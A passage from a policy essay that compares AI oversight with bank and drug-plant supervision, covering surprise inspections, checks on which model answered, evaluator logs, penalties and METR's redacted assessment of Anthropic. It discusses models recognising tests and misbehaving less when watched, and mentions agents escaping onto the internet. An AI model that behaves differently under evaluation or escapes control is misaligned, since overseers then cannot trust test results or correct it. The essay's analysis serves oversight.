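The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest US banks, disputes this for the United States in *GSIB scores and window dressing*. It argues that data from 2018 to 2023 do not clearly support the claim and that other economic forces may be involved. Business does slow in December, but that would not obviously affect banks near a threshold more than others.

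To separate the two explanations, Berry, Khan and Rezende also compared two US measures that are averaged over a quarter or a year with others that use the year-end figure. Banks adjusting their figures deliberately would have less reason to cut the averaged ones, and the results supported this. The Basel Committee has consulted on using averages for the international scores and preferred daily averages, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*.

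A supervisor that tests an AI company's safeguards on an agreed date has the same problem as one that relies on a bank's year-end balance sheet. Suppose a company's filters normally miss 4 per cent of dangerous requests, but extra staff reduce this to 1 per cent during the week of a review. The supervisor would record a miss rate of 1 per cent, while samples from every week of the quarter would average about 3.8 per cent.

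### Announced and unannounced plant inspections

A drug plant has no daily figure for how well its staff follow procedures, so an inspector who wants to see an ordinary day has to arrive unannounced. The FDA generally does this in the United States. Abroad, it has usually given several weeks' notice and offered a choice of dates, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL. Notice makes it more likely that the plant will be running when inspectors arrive, but it also gives staff time to destroy evidence. The laboratory officer at Intas who poured acid on torn printouts did so only when inspectors were already walking towards the room.

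The FDA first tried unannounced visits in India in the mid-2010s, after finding a growing number of violations there. The plants included Sun Pharmaceuticals' in Halol and Dr Reddy's in Visakhapatnam, and the aim was to keep staff from falsifying documents, according to *FDA increases Number of unannounced Inspections*. The agency ended that pilot in 2015. Congress later ordered another pilot with both short-notice and unannounced visits. It began in India in March 2022, but COVID-19 restrictions delayed it in China, according to RAPS's *Unannounced FDA inspections have started in India, not China*.

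By May 2024 the FDA had carried out 114 pilot inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced, according to *US FDA* (2025), a note by the certification organisation NSF. For comparison, the FDA's catalogue listed 597 drug manufacturing sites in India in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Smith and Ham (2025).

The number of visits does not show whether surprise helped. According to Chemical Industry Digest's *Indian Pharmaceutical Production Units Excel in 2023 US Inspections*, the FDA put 13 per cent of its 2023 inspections of Indian plants that export to the United States in its worst category, down from 26 per cent in 2014. The plants may have improved, perhaps partly because they feared unannounced visits. But the figures combine announced and unannounced visits, so they cannot show what surprise contributed.

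Even a comparison within the pilot would be weak. If surprise doubled the share of inspections in the worst category from 13 to 26 per cent, the FDA would expect about 24 such results from its 94 unannounced visits and two or three from the other 20. A gap that large would arise about one time in five even if surprise made no difference. With 145 inspections in each group, the FDA would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a doubling. It should also choose at random which plants get notice, because inspectors may otherwise save surprise visits for the plants they distrust. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that the FDA use better practices in designing its pilot.

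In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign plants making food, essential medicines and other medical products for Americans. In March 2026, *FDA warns four firms in India and Germany for GMP, BIMO violations* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported four warning letters, two of which followed unannounced inspections.

It is hard to tell from the wider figures whether the expansion worked. Warning letters about drugs rose from 167 in the 2024 fiscal year to 249 in 2025, but the FDA sent more than 60 letters in one day as part of a crackdown on advertising. Drug inspections fell slightly, according to Reed Smith.

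Surprise inspections have practical drawbacks. Transport can be unreliable in remote areas, and inspectors need an escort in some restricted economic zones, according to FDAnews' *FDA Begins Unannounced Inspections in India* (2022). Inspectors may also travel a long way and find that the production line is idle or that the only person who can explain a record is on holiday.

These costs would be lower at an AI company, where a supervisor with standing access could open the previous day's logs from its own office. The AI Office lacks such access, and the provider learns from its formal requests that an evaluation is coming.

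### Models that recognise tests

Even if the company doesn't know a test is coming, its model might detect from the questions that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models. The researchers, some from the UK's AI Security Institute, collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test.

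Given one test transcript and one real one, a model that guessed would score the test higher half the time. The weakest models in the study did so about 76 per cent of the time, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89 per cent. The newest model in each company's family did best, so later models may well do better. An earlier study from 2025 found rates of up to 83 per cent overall and 95 per cent for agents. The two studies used different transcripts, so their overall rates can't be compared to measure progress. Li and colleagues found that the scores for real conversations depended noticeably on which model took part.

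A model may recognise a test when asked but not think about it unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 finding that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Other researchers have found much lower rates. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in fewer than 5 per cent of cases under every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that models extremely rarely mentioned being tested, but warned that they may be aware of a test without writing it down.

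That warning seems justified. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models and found that, in each, a simple statistical tool could distinguish test prompts from real ones fairly well using the numbers the model computes internally while reading them. This shows that the information is present in the models, though not that they use it.

Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises results on both sides. In a 2025 experiment, changing models' internal awareness of a test shifted their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the shift varied between models. In another, adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. But a 2026 study of reasoning models with public weights found that adding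 or removing such reasoning had at most a small effect on their answers.

Some of these results may be compatible. Deleting the sentence "this is probably a test" from a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily delete the internal pattern that led to it, so the model might behave as before. The models and tasks also differed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities, so a model could be very good at recognising tests and show no sign of acting on that recognition.

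A calculation shows why a supervisor needs to know about both. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real tasks, recognises 80 per cent of tests as tests, and misbehaves in only 0.1 per cent of those. The supervisor would see misbehaviour in 0.28 per cent of tests (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1), little more than a quarter of the true rate. If recognition had no effect on the model's behaviour, the supervisor would see the true rate of 1 per cent.

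The error can also go in the opposite direction, because a model that treats its situation as unreal may take more risks. This was Anthropic's first explanation for Claude's break-ins.

One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of an advanced model because the model so often mentioned being tested. That was reasonable, but a supervisor cannot stop supervising whenever this happens. It could compare the test results with a random sample of the company's logs from real use, where there is no test to recognise. Those logs will contain few rare, dangerous requests, so the supervisor would still need to test how the model responds to them. It should ask the company how often the model recognised each test and whether it behaved differently when it did.

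### Matching the tested model to the one in use

A supervisor may also test one model while customers or staff use another. This can happen innocently, since companies often update their models and may compress one to make it cheaper to run. A company could also secretly substitute a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that outsiders struggle to detect this because they cannot see the weights or the computers running them.

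The simplest check is to compare version fingerprints. The supervisor calculates a hash of the weights it tested, and someone it trusts later calculates a hash of the weights on the servers that customers use. Matching hashes show that the weights are the same. A mismatch could come from anything from retraining to slightly rounding the weights to save memory, so the company would have to show what it changed and whether it repeated the tests. The company should also fingerprint the model's standing instructions, its filters and the software that connects it to tools, because any of these can change what the product does.

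The supervisor will sometimes need the old model itself. US drug manufacturers must keep a reserve sample of every batch, generally at least twice the amount needed for the required tests, until a year after the batch expires. If patients fall ill, a laboratory can test the same batch again.

A closer parallel is the rule that a contractor running a generic drug trial must keep samples of the drugs it tested, generally for at least five years. The FDA introduced this rule after some generic manufacturers in the 1980s submitted tests of the brand-name drug as if they were tests of their own versions. Leaving the samples with the contractor makes it harder for the manufacturer to replace them.

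An AI company could likewise keep a sealed copy of every version it tests or releases, and give the supervisor the hash. At the storage price used earlier, keeping a two-terabyte model for ten years would cost about $6,000. Unlike a tablet, the copy does not get used up or go stale. But each extra copy adds to the risk of theft, so the company should probably give it the same protection as its current models and break the seal only with the supervisor's authorisation.

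With a retained copy, the supervisor can compare the model's answers with those that customers receive. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes one such test, which measures how surprising a batch of answers would be if the advertised model had written them. One check takes 200 requests and a few minutes of computing, and costs less than $0.16 in fees. The method has to allow for legitimate differences, because companies run the same model with different settings and instructions. The paper reports trials on open models, whose weights anyone can download. For a closed model, only someone with the retained copy could score the answers.

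A company that substitutes only a few answers is harder to catch. If it used another model for one request in 100, a sample of 200 answers would include none from the other model about 13 per cent of the time. Even if the sample included one or two, they might not stand out.

### Proving which model answered

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular answer came from the model that was tested. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced a prototype called FlashProve. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one exact set of weights. It can then prove that those weights generated a given answer. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything about the weights.

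Earlier proofs were too slow to be useful. The only previous one for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (the pieces of words a model reads and writes), according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second for the same model on one chip.

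Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that proving an answer still takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as generating it. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor needs about 17 seconds to check it. Preparing the commitment takes 39 minutes, but the provider does this only once for about 16 million requests.

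Proving every answer would take a provider too much computing, but a supervisor would not need every proof. FlashProve can produce proofs after the model has answered, so the supervisor could pick 500 past answers at random and demand proofs for those. If the provider had used another model for 1 per cent of its answers, the sample would have a more than 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^500) of including at least one of them, and the provider could not produce a valid proof for it. At the speeds above, one chip would take about 80 minutes to make 500 proofs, and checking them would take less than two and a half hours.

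The provider would need to keep the requests and answers and commit to them before knowing which ones the supervisor would pick. The supervisor should also send some requests secretly or ask customers for their own copies, because a dishonest provider could otherwise log a different answer from the one it sent.

FlashProve is not ready for this yet. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that it can handle only 1,024 tokens per request, enough for a short conversation but not for an agent that works for hours. Anthropic described the work as "intermediate progress". Its researchers used a proof checker to verify the protocol's main guarantees, but Pogorelec notes that they do not promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code all match.

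A proof would show which weights produced an answer, but not whether those weights are safe or whether an outside filter was on. Razzaq reports that regulators could use such proofs to enforce a rule that only approved models may run. That would work only for servers the regulator knows about, so reconciling the company's chip-hours would still matter.

### Logs of the supervisor's own tests

A provider could undermine these checks if it watched the supervisor carry them out. Under its Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission can therefore make a provider disable any logs that could record the Commission's access to a model. It can do this only as far as necessary to protect the "integrity and confidentiality" of the evaluation.

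The regulation does not explain the danger further, but a provider that can read the Commission's prompts learns what the Commission suspects and how it tests for it. The provider could fix the few failures that the prompts revealed and leave similar ones unfixed. Even an honest provider might accidentally include the prompts in its next model's training data, and they would then no longer be a fair test.

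The Commission may find it hard to check that the logs are off. Many companies that run models promise not to keep certain customers' data, but *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) argues that customers usually have no way to verify this. In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported evidence of privacy failures at several such companies, including failures involving requests that were supposed to leave no data behind. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to these companies, then removed 125 services from its no-retention list.

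Disabling logs also has serious drawbacks. If someone stole the model's weights during an evaluation, investigators might not be able to tell whether the thief had used the Commission's access. A provider that disputed the findings could not check what the evaluators had done. And if an agent escaped onto the internet during testing, neither the evaluators nor the provider would have the logs they most needed.

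A better arrangement would keep the logs but stop the provider from reading them. The Commission would create two keys, one to lock log entries and one to open them. The provider's system would lock each entry with the first key as it wrote the entry, and only the Commission would hold the second. If the locked entries also formed a hash chain, neither side could later remove one without being detected.

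The server still has to decrypt a prompt to answer it, and the provider's engineers could read the prompt then. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a possible remedy, in which data stays encrypted except inside servers whose trustworthiness can be verified. Such a server could decrypt the prompt, run the model and encrypt the log entry without exposing any of it to the provider's staff. The Commission would have to trust the server's hardware and check its software.

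Different parts of the log could have different readers.

| Record | Who could read it during the evaluation | Who could read it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | The Commission | The provider, once the Commission has stopped using those prompts, or earlier if a court orders it |
| Changes the evaluators made to the model | The Commission | The provider, if it disputes the findings |
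| Log-ins and commands | The Commission and an independent security officer | Investigators of a suspected theft |
| Amount of data leaving the servers | The provider and the Commission | Both |

The provider could watch for theft without reading the Commission's prompts, by measuring only how much data leaves its servers. If each prompt and its answer take up 10 kilobytes, an evaluation with 100,000 prompts produces about 1 gigabyte of text. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 times as much, so the meter could trigger an alarm long before a thief had copied the whole model.

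## What happens after a finding, and who may see it

A supervisor that finds a problem has to decide what to do about it and whom to tell. Firms anticipate these decisions, so how much a supervisor finds depends partly on the penalty for hiding a problem and the likely consequences of admitting it.

### Penalties for deceiving an examiner or inspector

Under section 1517 of the US federal criminal code, anyone who corruptly obstructs a bank examination faces up to five years in prison. Section 1005 allows up to 30 years and a $1 million fine for false entries in a bank's books, including entries meant to deceive an examiner. At Keystone, two executives buried bank records in a trench on a ranch while examiners were investigating, and a jury convicted both of obstruction in 2000.

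The people who would have to hide information risk prison themselves, so a loan officer whose manager asks for a backdated file has a personal reason to refuse. A fine on the bank would not give the officer that reason. Regulators can also punish the bank with public orders and fines, which can exceed $2 million a day for the worst violations. The FDIC can end a bank's deposit insurance, which few banks would survive.

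Since 2012, drug law has treated a drug as adulterated if the plant that made it delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to let inspectors in. Selling an adulterated drug is illegal, so the FDA can act without proving that anything is wrong with the drug itself. Its guidance allows for reasonable delays, such as making an inspector put on protective clothing before entering a sterile room.

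The US can't easily prosecute the staff of a foreign plant, but the FDA can stop the plant's drugs at the border if they merely appear adulterated. The agency puts the plant on a list called an import alert, and officers can then hold its shipments without testing them. To get off the list, the manufacturer has to show that it has fixed the problem.

The FDA has a harsher response for companies that falsify data to win approval. It adopted its Application Integrity Policy in 1991, after the generic drug scandal of the 1980s. If the agency finds a pattern of false statements that puts a company's data in doubt, it stops reviewing the affected applications until it has checked the data. The company usually has to hire outside auditors and correct the problems they find. In 2009 the FDA applied the policy to Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib, so false shelf-life data for some drugs held up other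 applications that relied on the same plant.

This policy makes a small lie expensive. Suppose faking one test saves a company $1 million, but exposure would delay ten applications that are each worth $20 million a year. A one-year delay would cost $200 million, so faking the test pays only if the chance of being caught is below one in 200. A supervisor of model providers could adopt a similar policy. If it caught a company falsifying one evaluation, it would stop accepting any of the company's own test results and require outsiders to repeat the tests at the company's expense.

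### The AI Office's powers over a provider

For model providers, the EU's AI Act relies on fines, which are imposed on the company rather than its staff. The maximum under Article 101 is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The article requires the European Commission to base the amount on the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, and to take account of any commitments the company has made. If the provider appeals, the EU's Court of Justice can increase the fine as well as reduce or cancel it.

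Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, raised this possibility on 11 September after the incidents with OpenAI's agents. "The AI Act is fully enforced," he said. An order would usually follow a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable.

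Article 93 has some gaps. A provider can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Withdrawing a model from the market may not stop the company from using it internally, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never for sale. The maximum fine is the same for defying a withdrawal order as for ignoring a regulator's question.

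An embedded evaluator can only publish its criticism, or leave and say why. If Anthropic ended its arrangement with METR, Anthropic would lose some credibility but would not lose a licence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a small example. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR reported this but could not insist on finishing. It also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, so an evaluator may have more to fear than the company does from an arrangement ending.

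### When silence is cheaper than an answer

A company that cares only about money might refuse to answer a damaging question and pay the fine. Suppose the Commission asks such a company whether its agents have escaped onto the internet. They have, and admitting it would lead the Commission to restrict the model, costing the company €300 million in sales. If the company stays silent, there is a 50 per cent chance that the Commission will fine it €200 million. The Commission may also learn the truth from someone else and restrict the model anyway.

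Write D for the cost of the damaging answer, F for the fine, p for the chance of a fine, and q for the chance that the truth comes out some other way. Answering costs D. Silence has an expected cost of pF + qD, so it is cheaper when:

pF < (1 − q)D

| Chance that the truth comes out anyway | Expected fine | Expected loss from the restriction | Expected cost of silence | Cost of answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
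| 10% | €100 million | €30 million | €130 million | €300 million |
| 40% | €100 million | €120 million | €220 million | €300 million |
| 70% | €100 million | €210 million | €310 million | €300 million |

In this example, a company is better off answering once the chance of discovery passes two in three. Whistleblowers and cloud hosts' records raise that chance, so they make a company more likely to answer even if the supervisor never has to use them.

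A larger fine helps only up to a point. If the damaging answer would cost the company €2 billion, it would expect to save money by staying silent, even if it were certain to pay the €600 million maximum, as long as the chance of the answer being discovered anyway was below 70 per cent. Daily fines would make long silences more expensive. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but does not set a rate.

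A better remedy is to restrict the model until the company answers. A company that stayed silent would then be at least as badly off as if it had given the damaging answer, and it could also be fined. Similarly, under the drug rule on delayed inspections, a plant that keeps inspectors out cannot legally sell what it makes. For AI, the Commission would have to show that the restriction was proportionate, so this remedy would probably suit questions about serious dangers better than questions about copyright.

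### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

A supervisor can get honest answers and still fail to act on them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The bank had invested much of its customers' money in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Most of its deposits were too large to be fully insured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

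In late 2021 the Federal Reserve's supervisors criticised how the bank planned for a shortage of cash. In November 2022 they issued a finding about its models of interest-rate risk. They had also begun drafting an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its problems, but after more than seven months it was still unfinished. On 9 March customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day.

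The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, did more about Credit Suisse but could not save it either. According to its own review, FINMA carried out 108 on-site reviews of the bank between 2018 and 2022. These produced 382 points that required action, and FINMA classed the risk as high or critical in 113 of them. It also brought enforcement proceedings and reprimanded the bank. Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, and its rival UBS took it over in a deal arranged in a single weekend.

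Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that a supervisor must have powers and use them, and note that FINMA never used its strongest one. FINMA argued that it also needed more powers, since it could not, for example, fine a bank. Both explanations may be right. A supervisor with few credible steps between sending a letter and withdrawing a licence may keep sending letters.

A finding with no deadline can stay open for years without anyone deciding to leave it open. One way to prevent this is for the supervisor to attach a deadline and a consequence to each finding. A bank that has not fixed its cash planning in six months might have to stop growing until it does. An AI company that has not repaired a serious fault in its monitoring within 30 days might have to cut its internal agents off from the internet. The supervisor could still grant an extension, but it would have to record its reasons.

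### The cisplatin shortage

Supervisors sometimes hesitate to close a firm because doing so would hurt the people they are trying to protect. The Indian plant where an Intas employee poured acid on torn records made about half of the US supply of cisplatin, a cheap chemotherapy drug that doctors use against testicular, ovarian, lung and other cancers. Intas stopped production there after the inspection, and in February 2023 the FDA announced a shortage.

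In a survey that spring, 70 per cent of leading US cancer centres reported a shortage of cisplatin, and 93 per cent were short of carboplatin, a close substitute. The FDA let a Chinese manufacturer, Qilu, send cisplatin that the agency had not approved for the US market. The FDA no longer trusted the Intas plant's records and put the plant on an import alert. It exempted some scarce drugs, with extra checks before their release, because patients still needed them. The shortage lasted until mid-2024.

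Other manufacturers can't always fill such a gap. If a plant that makes half of a drug closes, and its competitors can each produce 20 per cent more, patients get only 60 per cent of the usual supply. The same could happen with AI. A hospital may be able to switch to another company's model in a few days, but if thousands of organisations switch at once, the other providers may not have enough chips to serve them.

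A supervisor needs penalties that hurt a firm without cutting off its customers. In 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the time, about $1.95 trillion, but customers could keep using their accounts. The limit stayed in place until June 2025, which gave the bank a strong reason to fix its problems. An AI supervisor could similarly stop a provider from taking new customers or releasing a more capable model, while letting existing customers keep using the current one.

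Customers can also prepare. Cornelißen advises companies that build on a model to treat its disappearance from the EU as a separate risk and to rehearse switching to a second provider. If enough customers did this, a threat to withdraw a model would be more believable.

### Confidential bank findings and published drug findings

US bank regulators keep most of their findings secret. A bank may not reveal its examination rating, even if the rating is good, and an examiner who discloses borrowers' names without permission can go to prison. Regulators publish formal orders, such as those against Citigroup, but not the ordinary findings that come before them. The public learned about Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings only after the bank failed.

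The main reason for secrecy is the danger of a bank run. A bank lends out or invests most of its deposits, so even a sound bank cannot repay all its customers at once. If a supervisor published every criticism, customers might panic over a fault that the bank could have fixed in a month. Secrecy may also make managers more willing to discuss their doubts with an examiner. But it stops outsiders from noticing when a supervisor has left the same problem unresolved for years.

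The FDA is much more open. It publishes warning letters and the overall result of many inspections, and releases Form 483s on request after removing trade secrets. Other manufacturers can learn what inspectors object to, and journalists can check whether the agency followed up. Anyone can read about the acid at Intas because the FDA published it. But the agency often blacks out product names, so a hospital pharmacist may learn that a plant is dirty without learning which drugs it makes.

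The banking argument for secrecy seems weak for AI companies. Their customers might leave after a bad finding, but they have no deposits to withdraw. Security flaws are a better reason for secrecy, because publishing a flaw could help an attacker, though that reason mostly disappears once the company has fixed it. Details of how to train a better model may need protection for longer.

A reasonable rule for AI would be to publish each serious finding once the company had fixed it, leaving out details that would help attackers or competitors. If the company missed its deadline, the supervisor would disclose that a serious problem remained. The supervisor should make the final decision about what to leave out. The Commission already has some of this power, because a provider that claims secrecy must justify the claim when asked.

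### What METR concluded about Anthropic

Anthropic made that decision itself. METR published two assessments of the company in November 2026, both about how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. Such a speedup matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may improve its models faster than anyone can check them.

Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question, according to Bot Mutiny. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

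Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where someone can clearly grade the result. METR said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. These scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a statistical range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

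METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration in October, though it was very unsure. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but researchers told METR that they had seen early signs of it doing so.

### How the public and private reports differed

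METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's own August risk report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the differences. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

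Brinsa reports that METR used the private figures to calculate a speedup of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because the uncertainty was far larger than the 0.03 gap between the estimate and two. The public statement may have been Anthropic's honest best guess, but it left out how close to two the estimate was and how uncertain it was.

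The difference affected how readers would judge the company's early-warning threshold, which METR thought the July models might already have crossed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the assessment and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A bank examiner can likewise compare a published figure with the bank's internal estimates, but can also order the bank to correct the figure.

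### Why Anthropic withheld the evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included important intermediate measurements and estimates of how quickly Anthropic's training methods were improving, as well as details of forecasts and of the bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

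Anthropic explained that the redacted information could help other AI developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, gave the same reason for the redactions in a letter to a House of Commons committee on 4 December, and also called the information highly commercially sensitive. The company would not give the committee the unredacted report. It accepted that this was a trade-off, which it said it was still assessing.

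Publishing a document that explains how to remove a bottleneck could speed up the race that Anthropic says it wants to slow, so it is reasonable not to publish everything. That risk is a weaker reason to refuse to show the document in confidence to a public authority. Bank supervisors routinely read trade secrets without publishing them. Anthropic may worry that a parliamentary committee would leak, and a permanent supervisor with secure offices would partly address that worry.

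METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, according to Brinsa, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get a report at all. He also supported a proposal that the US Congress use its legal powers to demand the full version.

Cotra (2026) had made a broader case for openness in September, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that it is too early to talk mainly about auditing AI companies, because there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A company may report good results on a safety test when training has only taught the model to do well on that test. Cotra thinks nobody can develop proper standards if outsiders have to trust judgments based on hidden evidence.

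This is a stronger reason for openness in AI than in banking, where the definition of a loan is already settled when an examiner finds that a borrower can't repay one. METR's conclusion depended on choices that changed the answer from 1.1 to 2.9, and other researchers might have made different choices if they had seen the data.

### Capture at the New York Fed

Outsiders who cannot see the evidence have to rely on the people who did, so those people's independence matters more. Legal powers do not guarantee that independence. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had missed so many problems. His 2009 report described staff who deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own managers. One told him they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks.

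Some supervisors wanted to stay on good terms with banks because they depended on the banks for information. They had a legal right to it, but a helpful bank could make their work much easier. Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up and encouraging them to disagree.

The recommendations were hard to carry out. Carmen Segarra, who joined the New York Fed in 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. In some of them, colleagues seemed reluctant to press the bank. The New York Fed fired her after seven months. She sued, claiming that it had punished her for refusing to change a critical finding. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed the case without deciding which account was true.

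### How independent is METR?

Embedded evaluators face the pressures that Beim described but lack bank examiners' legal powers. Gyges argues that METR was too close to Anthropic from the start. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Gyges would apply the same standard to METR and suggests that an accounting firm publicly review METR's conflicts of interest.

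METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to people with a stake in Anthropic. METR received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND that was funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects the grant was always meant for METR but admits there is no proof.

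METR has told reporters that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The November assessment took about 27 weeks of one person's work. That much work may be enough to answer one question well, but not to monitor a company all year.

METR's record answers part of the criticism. In a May review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing response as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests. Few captured evaluators would publish such a review. But METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk both times this year. The risk may really have been low, or an evaluator may find it easier to criticise evidence than conclusions.

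METR also disclosed that during the November assessment, one of its team members discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the team member's work. Disclosure lets readers take the conflict into account, but they cannot know how the prospect of a job affected the team member's questions.

Written rules do not always cover such cases. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. He argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that the standard cannot stop a company from using the hope of future access to influence an evaluation. In his invented example, an evaluator gives a company a favourable review because it has offered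 him a much better-paid job and he wants it to invite him back.

Anthropic's own criteria cover some of these problems: it wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that needs the company's permission to continue its work can't be fully independent operationally, however honest its staff are. A public authority with its own budget and a legal right of access would come closer, though Beim's findings suggest that it would also need staff who are willing to argue.

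### A supervisor with the authority to stop a system

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose starting with a contract instead of waiting for a law. A supervisory team would work inside each AI company with the same access as an employee. Participating companies would pay for the teams through a common fund, so that no company could cut off its own supervisors' pay. A team that found a problem would report it to a named senior manager, then to the company's board, and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

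The supervisor could stop a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment

The last of these powers would address the Hugging Face incident most directly. A supervisor with this power could have stopped OpenAI's tests in late June, but only if it had recognised the danger that OpenAI's staff missed.

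The person with the power to order a stop would not report to the company's chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. The contract would state what evidence a stop requires, how long it lasts and how the company can appeal. The supervisor would also have to record its decisions not to act. Such a record would have been useful at Silicon Valley Bank. The supervisor's staff would have to wait before taking a job at a company they had supervised.

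The proposed rules for emergency stops don't quite match the paper's description of the independent body. The supervisor could impose a short stop, but only the independent body could extend it. Elsewhere, the paper describes this body as five to seven people who judge companies' public answers about who controls their systems. They would not inspect models or certify safety, so they would struggle to decide whether a training run should stay stopped for another month. The body would need technical staff and access to the evidence, which would make it much more like a regulator.

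A company can also escape supervision that rests on a contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a company facing an order to halt years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country. They want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to insist on supervision, and they expect a law to be necessary eventually. The power to stop training or releases would take effect only after a set number of companies had signed, so that no single company is put at a disadvantage.

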